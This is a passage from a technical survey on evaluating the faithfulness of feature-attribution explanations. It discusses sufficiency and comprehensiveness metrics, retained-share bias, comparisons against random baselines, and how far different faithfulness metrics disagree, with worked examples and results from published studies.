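Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified this bias. In the sufficiency test, the retained share, the expected fraction of the input left in place, is simply the average attribution score:

retained share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. Two methods can rank the tokens identically and still keep very different amounts of text. Huang and Chan calculated the original soft scores for IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

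| Attribution | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| InputXGrad | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores ranked second of eight on Soft-NS, ahead of all four gradient methods, which kept only 18 to 21 words. The two attributions that kept the most words ranked highest, and the two that kept the fewest ranked lowest. The bias from word count is less visible on Soft-NC, where random scores ranked in the middle even though they removed the most words.

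Reporting results relative to a random baseline does not solve the problem, because dividing every method's score by the same random score leaves their order unchanged. Zhao and Shan take the logarithm of this ratio, so values below zero are worse than random. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds Soft-NS and Soft-NC together and also reports the logarithm of the ratio to random. Its method averaged 1.81 on short factual prompts, compared with 0.59 for the runner-up, InputXGrad. *Noiser*'s lead could come from better attribution scores or simply from higher ones. Adding the two metrics can make the bias worse, because a high average attribution score can raise both.

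### Equalizing the retained share

Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen separately for each text so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

A power α above 1 lowers the scores and one below 1 raises them, but they stay between 0 and 1 and keep their order. A program finds α by trying values and narrowing the range.

In this example, a text has three tokens and the model uses only token 1. Methods A and B rank the tokens in the same order, but A gives higher scores. Huang and Chan keep or remove whole tokens at random, so the expected Soft-NS here equals the probability of keeping token 1. The table shows the scores before and after setting the retained share to 0.30.

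| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Retained share | Expected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| B, original scores | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| A, α = 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| B, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The correction shrinks A's lead from 0.44 to 0.04. The remaining difference comes from how the scores are spread over the tokens, which the metric is meant to reward. Soft-NC has the same expected values here, because the probability that the comprehensiveness test removes token 1 equals the probability that the sufficiency test keeps it. For comprehensiveness, the target π is therefore the share *removed*, and the retained share is 1 − π.

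No single target is obviously right, so Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They average the scores from 15 random masks at each target, plot the averages and report the area under the curve. This requires 285 runs of the model per text for each metric, or more if the output has several tokens to test.

The power correction cannot reach every target when an attribution contains exact zeros, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives 60% of the tokens a score of zero, no positive power can raise the retained share above 0.40. The evaluator then needs another rule for the higher targets, such as adding a tiny amount to every score, and that rule will affect the area under the curve.

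Masking whole tokens also gives up part of the original purpose of soft erasure, which was to avoid removing tokens completely. Zhao and Aletras did this by masking individual numbers inside each embedding. Huang and Chan's version keeps some tokens intact and removes others in every altered input, so the erasure is gradual only when averaged over many masks. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

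### Results after the correction

Huang and Chan tested nine attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets (IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ) and two text-generation datasets (TellMeWhy and WikiBio). One of the nine, Grad-ELLM, is their own and combines gradients with the similarities that the model uses to calculate attention. The table gives the average areas under the curves.

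| Model and metric | Random scores | Grad-ELLM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sufficiency | 0.427 | 0.487 | 0.505 (DeepLIFT) |
| Mistral, sufficiency | 0.365 | 0.454 | 0.467 (InputXGrad and Saliency) |
| Llama, comprehensiveness | 0.779 | 0.919 | 0.887 (DeepLIFT) |
| Mistral, comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.520 | 0.517 (DeepLIFT) |

The correction worked as intended for sufficiency. Random scores came last on all five datasets for both models, including IMDb with Llama, where they had previously come second.

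The comprehensiveness results are much less reassuring. On SST2 with Mistral, random scores beat every attribution method, with 0.466 against 0.458 for ReAGent and 0.314 for Value Zeroing. On SST2 with Llama, they came second to Grad-ELLM, with 0.312 against 0.315. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores still had a higher average comprehensiveness than DeepLIFT, InputXGrad and Integrated Gradients.

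Huang and Chan argue that their metrics do not simply reward attributions that spread their scores widely, because random scores are spread the most evenly yet do poorly. The sufficiency results support this, but the SST2 comprehensiveness results do not.

Grad-ELLM's first place on comprehensiveness is also weaker evidence than it looks. On BoolQ with Llama, the scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, because partly erased prompts changed the predictions more than an all-zero input did. This dataset dominates the Llama average, and without it Grad-ELLM would fall from first to fourth. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of model layers that Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using the same corrected metrics. But they limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save computation, whereas Zhao and Shan had allowed up to 3,000.

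Grad-ELLM's rank also depended on how the model processed the altered text. In the main tests, the model recalculated its attention weights for each altered input. When Huang and Chan instead reused the weights from the intact text, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine on average comprehensiveness with Llama but remained first with Mistral.

The curves for SST2 with Llama also show how much text the test must keep or remove before the methods beat random scores. On sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept between about 50% and 65% of the text. On comprehensiveness, some did so once the test removed at least 60%. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needs that much context for the task or the attributions put the top tokens in the wrong order. Either way, the result matters for highlights shown to readers, which usually cover far less than half of a text.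 Huang and Chan's illustrations mark only each method's top 10 or 20% of tokens.

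## Comparing a selection with random selections

Rescaling scores and matching lengths make explanations comparable, but they don't show whether an explanation is better than a random one. Deleting random words also lowers a model's confidence, so an evaluator needs the chance level, which is the score of a random selection of words from the same input.

### Drawing matched selections

For a rationale, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

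1. Score the rationale, for example by deleting it and recording the drop in the predicted class's probability.
2. Draw a random selection with the same number of tokens from the same text.
3. Delete the random selection in the same way and record the drop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the rationale's score with the results.

Random draws should include only text that the explanation method could have selected. If the method never selects the question or the task instructions, draws that delete them can cause unusually large drops and make the rationale look worse than it is.

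Deleting 20 adjacent words leaves most sentences intact, while deleting 20 scattered words can damage nearly all of them. A rationale that is one continuous phrase should therefore be compared with other continuous phrases of the same length that start at random positions.

When the selection is made up of passages, each random selection should have the same number of passages and, as closely as possible, the same total length. If a language model names passages 2, 5 and 9 out of twelve, there are only 220 possible sets of three, so the evaluator can score all of them instead of sampling. If it names passages 5, 6 and 7, there are only ten sets of three adjacent passages, including the one it named. A random choice would be the best of the ten one time in ten, so a single question can't give strong evidence that the model chose better than chance.

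When an attribution is scored by AOPC, the evaluator compares it with random orderings instead of random sets. The evaluator shuffles the tokens and scores each order on the same removal grid.

### A worked example

Suppose that deleting a rationale of 20 scattered words from a 200-word review lowers the predicted probability by 0.30. The evaluator then deletes 200 random sets of 20 words, with these invented results:

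| Drop in probability | Number of random sets |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 60 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 56 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 25 |
| 0.30 or more | 9 |

The random drops average 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The rationale's score is 0.19 above this average, or 2.7 times the average. It is higher than 191 of the 200 random scores, which puts it at about the 95th percentile.

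The difference, 0.19, keeps the units of the original score and is easy to average over a dataset. The ratio, 2.7, is easy to understand, but ratios become unstable when the random average is close to zero. The percentile doesn't depend on the units, but it can't distinguish a good rationale from an excellent one if both beat every draw. Reporting the difference together with the percentile avoids most of these problems.

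The evaluator can estimate how often a random selection would do at least as well by counting the rationale itself as one of the draws. This gives (9 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.05, and keeps the estimate above zero when no draw reaches the rationale's score.

Beating a random selection is not very difficult. Many words in a review are function words like "the" and "was", so a fixed list of emotional words would probably beat random selections without using any information about the model. Drawing the random selections only from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs makes the test harder.

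### How many draws are enough

The necessary number of draws depends on the quantity reported. For the example, the standard errors are:

| Draws | Error of the random average | Error of a share near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

It takes about 310 draws to estimate the random average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 1,800 draws to estimate a percentile near the 95th to within one percentage point.

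A dataset average needs far fewer draws per text because the errors largely cancel out. With 1,000 similar texts and ten draws for each, the standard error from the random draws is about 0.001. The evaluator should still subtract each text's random average before averaging over the dataset, because the chance level varies between texts. Methods that select the same number of words in the same shape can share the draws.

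### The chance level of the four small models

The four small models of Edin and colleagues have only 24 removal orders each, so we can calculate the average over all orders exactly. After k of the four features are removed in a random order, each feature is missing with probability k/4. In the linear models, each feature adds a fixed amount, so the expected drops after one to four removals are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625.

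In the OR model, a pair stops contributing only when both its features are removed. The probabilities of this after one, two, three and four removals are 0, 1/6, 1/2 and 1, which average 0.417. In the AND model, removing either feature is enough, so the probabilities are 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 1, which average 0.833.

| Model | Chance AOPC | Chance NAOPC | Best AOPC minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (linear) | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
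| f₂ (linear) | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| f₃ (OR) | 0.417 | 0.33 | 0.183 |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.833 | 0.67 | 0.092 |

A normalized score of 0.6 is therefore better than chance for the linear and OR models but worse than chance for the AND model. For example, the removal order x₄, x₃, x₁, x₂ has an NAOPC of 0.60 on f₁, which is better than chance. The order x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ has a higher NAOPC of 0.64 on f₄, but half of all possible orders for that model score higher still.

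Subtracting the chance level does not make different models comparable either. A perfect attribution beats chance by 0.125 on f₁ and by 0.275 on f₂. An evaluator who knows the upper limit can correct for this by dividing the lead over chance by the largest possible lead:

chance-adjusted score = (AOPC − chance level) / (upper limit − chance level)

This score is 0 at chance level and 1 for the best order. The two example orders score 0.20 on f₁ and −0.09 on f₄.

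The removal grid also changes the chance level. If every token contributes independently, removing a random 10% of the tokens removes 10% of the null difference on average. Random rankings then have a comprehensiveness of 17.2% of the null difference on ERASER's grid, but 50.5% on the full grid for a 100-token text.

### Random orderings in the early benchmarks

Samek and colleagues plotted the score of each heatmap method relative to random orderings and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of randomness. Derivative-based heatmaps did worse than random on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. For the same classifier, these heatmaps were clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first removals. The classifier had been trained on MIT Places images, and Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to its lack of training on images like those in SUN397.

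They also noticed that all the methods beat random selection by less on these two collections than on ILSVRC2012, which has less cluttered images. In a cluttered scene, evidence for the class is almost everywhere, so a random region is likely to contain some. A small lead over random selection can therefore result from widespread evidence rather than a poor heatmap.

DeYoung and colleagues averaged ERASER's random baselines over ten runs. Random comprehensiveness ranged from −0.001 on Evidence Inference to 0.081 on e-SNLI, and random sufficiency from −0.026 to 0.487. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, gradient scores had a sufficiency of 0.226, slightly worse than the 0.224 for random scores. Ten runs are enough for averages over thousands of texts, but the published table doesn't give the spread of the random scores, so readers can't tell from it how unusual an attribution's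 score is on an individual text.

### When the test data differ from the training data

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful when a classifier received unfamiliar text. Their six review datasets form two groups, one with SST, IMDB and Yelp and the other with three kinds of Amazon product reviews. They tested each classifier, without retraining, on the other two datasets in its group.

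In many of these 12 out-of-domain tests, normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness were higher than on familiar text. But random rankings often improved as well. Their comprehensiveness rose in 10 of the 12 tests, though their sufficiency rose in only four. The table compares two attribution methods with random rankings on normalized comprehensiveness:

| Training data | Test data | Method | Method's score | Random score | Lead |
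|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | DeepLIFT | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | SST | DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | IMDB | DeepLIFT | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| SST | SST | Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SST | IMDB | Scaled attention | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| SST | Yelp | Scaled attention | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

DeepLIFT's apparent improvement disappears after subtracting the random score. But scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, increased its lead over chance on both unfamiliar datasets, although it may just have had more room to score above chance there.

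Scaled attention beat random rankings in every test, but other methods did not. For the classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on pantry product reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLIFT and 0.22 for plain attention. Some methods failed to beat random rankings even when the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of review. For pantry reviews, DeepLIFT was below chance on both metrics.

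Chrysostomou and Aletras sensibly recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random rankings. They also suggest that a larger lead over random means a more faithful explanation. This is reasonable for methods tested on the same model and data, but not across datasets. Perfect attributions can have very different leads, as in the two linear models.

The random scores also provide information about the classifier. If every token contributed independently, random rankings would score 0.205 on both metrics, the average of the 2, 10, 20 and 50% thresholds. The Yelp classifier tested on SST had a random sufficiency of 0.41 and comprehensiveness of 0.17. This resembles the OR model, where a few remaining features are enough to preserve the prediction and removing a few has little effect. The instruments classifier on its own test data was closer to the AND model, with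 a random sufficiency of 0.16 and comprehensiveness of 0.26. Clipping and erratic behaviour on damaged text could also contribute to these differences.

Selected words can be informative even when their score is below chance. Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new classifiers on only the selected words. The classifier trained on the 20% of each pantry review that DeepLIFT ranked highest had an F1 score of 67.2, compared with 70.2 for the full text. InputXGrad beat chance on both erasure metrics, but the classifier trained on its selections had an F1 score of only 48.6. The new classifiers could learn to interpret fragments, unlike the original classifier, which had learned only from complete reviews.

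Li and colleagues reused this design to test a training method intended to make explanations more faithful. Most attributions again scored better than random rankings. Scores were higher on familiar text than on unfamiliar text for every training dataset except Yelp. Because scores can rise or fall when the data change, an evaluator can't rely on a fixed adjustment and needs to draw new random rankings for each test set.

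Random rankings can also expose artificially inflated scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise erasure scores by detecting erased inputs and changing the model's output on them. On Evidence Inference, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of random rankings from 0.05 to 0.65, so LIME's lead over random shrank from 0.11 to 0.01. Attention and gradient scores, both 0.61, fell below the random score. The comparison did not expose the manipulation on sufficiency, where LIME's lead over random grew from 0.06 to 0.29.

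### Random curves and ratios in recent studies

Some recent evaluations remove tokens in three orders: most important first, least important first and random. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B on 350 reading-comprehension questions. They hid up to 20% of the context from the model's attention and used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the new answer matched the original. They then subtracted the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve, so a larger difference is better.

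| Method | Most important first | Least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS (their method) | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| Random | not reported | not reported | −0.006 |

The random gap is the difference between two independent random orderings. Its expected value is zero for any model, so it is useful for checking the procedure for errors but does not show where the random curve lies. If the area under that curve were 0.78, AtMan's top-ranked tokens would be no more important than random ones, and its whole gap would come from identifying unimportant tokens.

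The midpoint between a ranking and its reverse can't replace the random curve. In the OR model, removing the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ gives an AOPC of 0.60, and the reverse order gives 0.40. The midpoint is 0.50, but the chance level is 0.417.

Other studies divide by the random score. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, explained a model that predicts from recordings of brain activity whether a person is moving, or imagining moving, the left or right fist. They ranked the electrodes by relevance and erased the signals of the top ten, one after another. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network, had an average AOPC of 0.804, and random electrode orders averaged 0.052. They report that LRP scored 15.54 times as high as random. Their comparison method, which multiplies the input by its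 gradient, scored 6.58 times as high as random.

LRP scored much higher than random selection, but the ratio of their scores is imprecise. The random scores had a standard deviation of 0.271 over 596 samples, so a 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. Over this interval, the ratio falls from about 27 to 11, while the difference stays between 0.73 and 0.77. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because the samples came from only about a tenth of the study's 106 participants.

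Ratios are even less useful when the random average is zero or negative. On Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues reported a comprehensiveness of 0.046 for gradient scores and −0.001 for random scores. The ratio is −46, although the gradient scores did better than random.

### Dropping random words from a rationale

Comparing a rationale with random selections from the whole text can show that it beats chance, but not whether the model's prediction depends on every part of it. Carton and colleagues test this with fidelity curves. They randomly remove from 0% to 100% of the rationale's tokens, in steps of 5 percentage points, and average the normalized scores over several trials at each step.

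For sufficiency, the model receives only the remaining rationale tokens. For comprehensiveness, it receives everything else, including the dropped tokens. Comprehensiveness falls quickly if a dropped token can support the prediction by itself, and slowly if the token only works in combination with others that are still in the rationale.

Carton and colleagues interpret each combination of fast and slow declines. The last two columns of the table show the expected scores after dropping half of a simple ten-token rationale, assuming that the rest of the text has no effect on the prediction.

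| Their interpretation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Simple example | Sufficiency at 50% | Comprehensiveness at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Fast | Fast | Every token adds a tenth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redundancy | Slow | Fast | Any one token is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Dependence | Fast | Slow | All ten tokens are necessary | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevance | Slow | Slow | One useful token, nine useless | 0.5 | 0.5 |

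The examples support their interpretations of redundancy and dependence, but not of irrelevance. They expect useless tokens to slow the decline because dropping them has no effect. However, dropping half of the rationale removes the one useful token in half of the trials, so the average curve is the same as for a concise rationale whose tokens contribute equally.

The evaluator can tell these cases apart by looking at the scores of individual trials, which are all 0.5 for the concise rationale but either 0 or 1 for the one with nine useless tokens. The evaluator can also plot the number of tokens dropped instead of the percentage, because a padded rationale can lose more tokens before its score falls by a given amount.

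For human rationales and RoBERTa, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fairly quickly on the three single-text datasets, which is a sign of redundancy. Redundancy is plausible there because a film review, for example, often expresses the same opinion several times. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly slowly, which suggests dependence. This is also plausible, since MultiRC questions are designed to require several sentences.

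On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. The paper's text attributes this to irrelevance, but its table of interpretations lists the same pattern as brevity. FEVER rationales are single continuous passages, which could contain both necessary and unnecessary words. Both explanations can produce the same average curves, so the FEVER result can't show which is right.

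## Measuring how far faithfulness metrics disagree

An explanation method can beat random selections on one metric and still rank below its competitors on another. Chan and colleagues found such conflicts among widely used faithfulness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues formally define two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition, and neither is rank-equivalent to infidelity, which measures the squared error when an attribution is used to predict how changing the input changes the output.

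One example is enough to prove that metrics are not equivalent, so non-equivalence doesn't show how common reversals are. To find that out, an evaluator has to rank the same methods under each metric and compare the rankings.

### Comparing two rankings

The evaluator scores every method on the same texts and model, and reverses the direction of any metric where lower is better. In this invented example, the third metric is the share of tokens the evaluator must remove before the predicted class changes.

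| Method | Comprehensiveness (rank) | Sufficiency (rank) | Tokens to change the class (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 (1) | 0.20 (3) | 12% (1) |
| B | 0.38 (2) | 0.08 (1) | 31% (4) |
| C | 0.25 (3) | 0.11 (2) | 18% (2) |
| D | 0.12 (4) | 0.30 (4) | 25% (3) |

Four methods form six pairs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency order four of them the same way and reverse two, A–B and A–C. Kendall's correlation subtracts the reversed pairs from the matching ones and divides by the total:

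τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between a method's two ranks, so it penalizes one large move more than several small ones. For n methods without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 60 = 0.40

| Metrics compared | Reversed pairs | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
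| Comprehensiveness and tokens to change the class | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Sufficiency and tokens to change the class | 4 of 6 | −0.33 | −0.40 | No |

The first two comparisons have identical correlations, but only the first changes which method an evaluator would recommend. Evaluators should therefore report both the correlation and whether the recommended method changes.

A correlation between rankings of only four methods is weak evidence. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a τ of at least 0.33 with any given ranking nine times in 24, and matches it exactly one time in 24.

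The choice of methods also affects τ. If the evaluator adds a random baseline that comes last on all three metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree on four more pairs. This raises τ from 0.33 to 0.60, although the metrics still disagree just as much about the four original methods.

A reversed pair may also reflect a trivial difference in scores. B and C differ by only 0.03 on sufficiency, so their order might change with another sample of texts. The evaluator can check this by repeatedly resampling the texts and counting how often each pair keeps its order. If two scores are equal, the pair is neither matching nor reversed, and a version of τ called τ-b adjusts the divisor for such ties.

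### Single inputs and dataset averages

Two metrics can agree on every text and still disagree about the averages. Suppose an evaluator compares methods A and B on ten texts, and A is slightly better on nine of them:

| Metric | A's lead on each of nine texts | A's lead on the tenth | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.012 |
| Sufficiency, reversed | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.013 |

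A does better than B on the first nine texts and worse on the tenth, according to both metrics. But B's lead in comprehensiveness on the tenth text is large enough to give it the better average, while A has the better average sufficiency.

Two metrics can also agree on the dataset averages while often disagreeing on individual texts. Suppose each metric favors A on 60% of texts, but their preferences are unrelated. They agree on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the texts, although A is likely to win on both averages. Agreement on the averages is enough for choosing a method for the whole dataset, but not for deciding which of two explanations to trust for a particular text. For that purpose, it is better to compare the rankings on each text and then average the correlations.

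Some studies instead take one explanation method and correlate its scores on two metrics across inputs. This tests whether the metrics give good scores to explanations of the same inputs. The result can be misleading because inputs differ in how much the output can change. If a text has a large null difference, the output can drop a lot when measuring both comprehensiveness, where a large drop is good, and sufficiency, where it is bad. The metrics can then seem to conflict even if they rank the methods identically on every text.

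### Reliability tests from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted tests that psychologists use to check whether questionnaires and examiners give consistent results. In their analogy, each image is an examiner, the explanation methods are the tests it administers, and the metric marks the results. They check three kinds of consistency:

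- **Inter-rater reliability** is high if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The measure is Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. With many images and no ties, it is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings.
- **Inter-method reliability** is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
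- **Internal consistency** is high if two metrics give high scores to the same explanations.

Tomsett and colleagues used one neural network, which classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 86% accuracy. They tested four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images, along with an edge detector that ignores the classifier. They calculated two versions of AOPC over 100 steps, one replacing the most important pixels first and the other replacing the least important first. Their third metric was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone.

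The highest α for any metric was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. This was partly due to the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on that metric. Without the edge detector, α fell to 0.37, and then to 0.13 when random colors replaced the removed pixels instead of the dataset's average color. The single-pixel metric had an α between 0.04 and 0.18.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores don't reliably predict which method will do best on a new image. This is a fair warning for anyone choosing a method, but a low α doesn't prove the metric is faulty. Different methods may really be better on different images, and an accurate metric would then rank them differently from image to image.

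More worrying, the ranking of methods changed with the order in which pixels were removed. When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method was gradient times input or SHAP, depending on the replacement color. When the least important were removed first, gradient times input came last, and the best methods were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which never uses the classifier.

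For individual images, the correlation between most-important-first and least-important-first AOPC scores ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Lower scores are better when the least important pixels are removed first, and the published formula doesn't reverse them. If the correlations use the unreversed scores, 0.77 means that SHAP tended to do well on one metric for images where it did badly on the other. Changing only the replacement color also had a considerable effect. The two versions of most-important-first AOPC, which used different colors, had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly argues that rankings on image deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

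Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that metrics *can* be unreliable, and recommend repeating the checks for each model and dataset. The results do not transfer directly to ERASER's scores, because replacing 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels removes about 10% of it, whereas ERASER's sufficiency removes at least half of a text. The tests work equally well on text, with each text taking the place of an image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of the tests, again on images.

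### Disagreement among many metrics

Pairwise correlations become hard to read when there are many metrics. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) instead measure how widely each method's rank varies. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D volumes and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape). Eleven of the metrics concern faithfulness.

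On images, occlusion ranked 2nd of 17 methods on a metric that correlates attributions with changes in the output, but 16th on pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance. LRP Attention, an attention-based method, ranked 16th on the first metric and 1st on the second. Occlusion's ranks on all 11 faithfulness metrics have a standard deviation of about 5, as large as the 4.9 expected from random ranks.

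For point clouds, the average standard deviation of the ranks was 2.90 and 2.97 for two of the network architectures, where 11 methods were available. Random ranks from 1 to 11 have a standard deviation of 3.16, so the faithfulness metrics agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. On images, most tests were significant for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but only about 27% were for occlusion, InputXGrad, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. These figures cover robustness and complexity metrics as well as faithfulness metrics. At the significance level used, random ranks would pass about 10% of the time, so even 27% indicates some agreement. High agreement doesn't mean that a method is good, since Kernel SHAP ranked between 8th and 17th on every faithfulness metric for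 images.

Metrics with similar procedures, such as pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which all add or remove pixels step by step, produced similar rankings. ROAD, a removal metric designed to avoid unfamiliar inputs, ranked the methods differently, as did a metric that accounts for the model's uncertainty. The published image ranks imply a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 between pixel flipping and deletion, but about 0.1 between pixel flipping and ROAD. Klein and colleagues found that the two corrected metrics were negatively correlated with the metrics they were meant to improve. Agreement among several metrics is therefore weak evidence if they all remove features in similar ways.

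Tied scores can create false agreement. For 3D volumes, three of the faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, which largely matches the row order of the published table. This is probably because the metrics produced tied or missing scores and the software ranked the methods in the order it received them.

Klein and colleagues excluded language from their benchmark because it has its own explanation methods and metrics. Their "sufficiency" metric tests whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction, which is unrelated to ERASER's sufficiency. The benchmark therefore can't show how often ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree on text, although similar procedures probably tend to agree on more than just images.

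*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) applies three metrics to models of tabular data, such as credit records. The attributions come from three methods, each with four choices of reference input, and random attributions are included as well. PGI measures how much the prediction changes when the top k features are perturbed. Ablation tracks the model's performance as features are perturbed in order of importance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others.

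Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the metrics, and say that using Spearman's or Kendall's correlation made no difference. However, PGI and ablation had the same top three explanations in the same order on all five datasets, even though their full rankings differed. Bottleneck distance shared only four of those 15 top-three explanations, and its top explanation never matched theirs.

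Much of the disagreement about the best explanations therefore comes from bottleneck distance, which rewards explanations for resembling the others. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that a bad explanation could rank first on it if most of the candidates were bad. But rankings on a single perturbation metric can also change with k. On a dataset of spam emails, three different reference inputs ranked first on PGI as k increased, with changes after the top 11 and top 41 features.

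### Court decisions

For text, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* allows a direct comparison of four metrics on explanations of a BERT-based classifier, which predicts from long documents whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The paper reports normalized sufficiency, normalized comprehensiveness, and the classifier's F1 score on the rationale alone (higher is better) and on the text without it (lower is better). Unlike the normalized scores, F1 depends on the correct label.

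The table shows seven of the nine techniques. MaRC searches for the best set of tokens to keep, and ISR combines several attribution methods and chooses among them for each text.

| Technique | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1 on rationale alone | F1 without rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
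| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC wins on both normalized metrics, attention on F1 with the rationale alone, and LIME on F1 without it. These are also the winners among all nine techniques. The full rankings of the seven compare as follows:

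| Metrics compared | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | Kendall's τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness | 4 of 21 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Normalized sufficiency and F1 on rationale alone | 7 of 21 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness and F1 without rationale | 9 of 21 | 3 | 0.00 |

The two normalized metrics agree fairly well. They rank four pairs of techniques in opposite orders, but the techniques in each pair differ by 0.03 or less on sufficiency, so these may be near-ties. However, much of the agreement comes from MaRC, and without it τ-b falls from 0.55 to 0.36. MaRC is designed to find text that preserves the prediction when kept and destroys it when removed, so it is optimized for almost the same quantities that the metrics measure.

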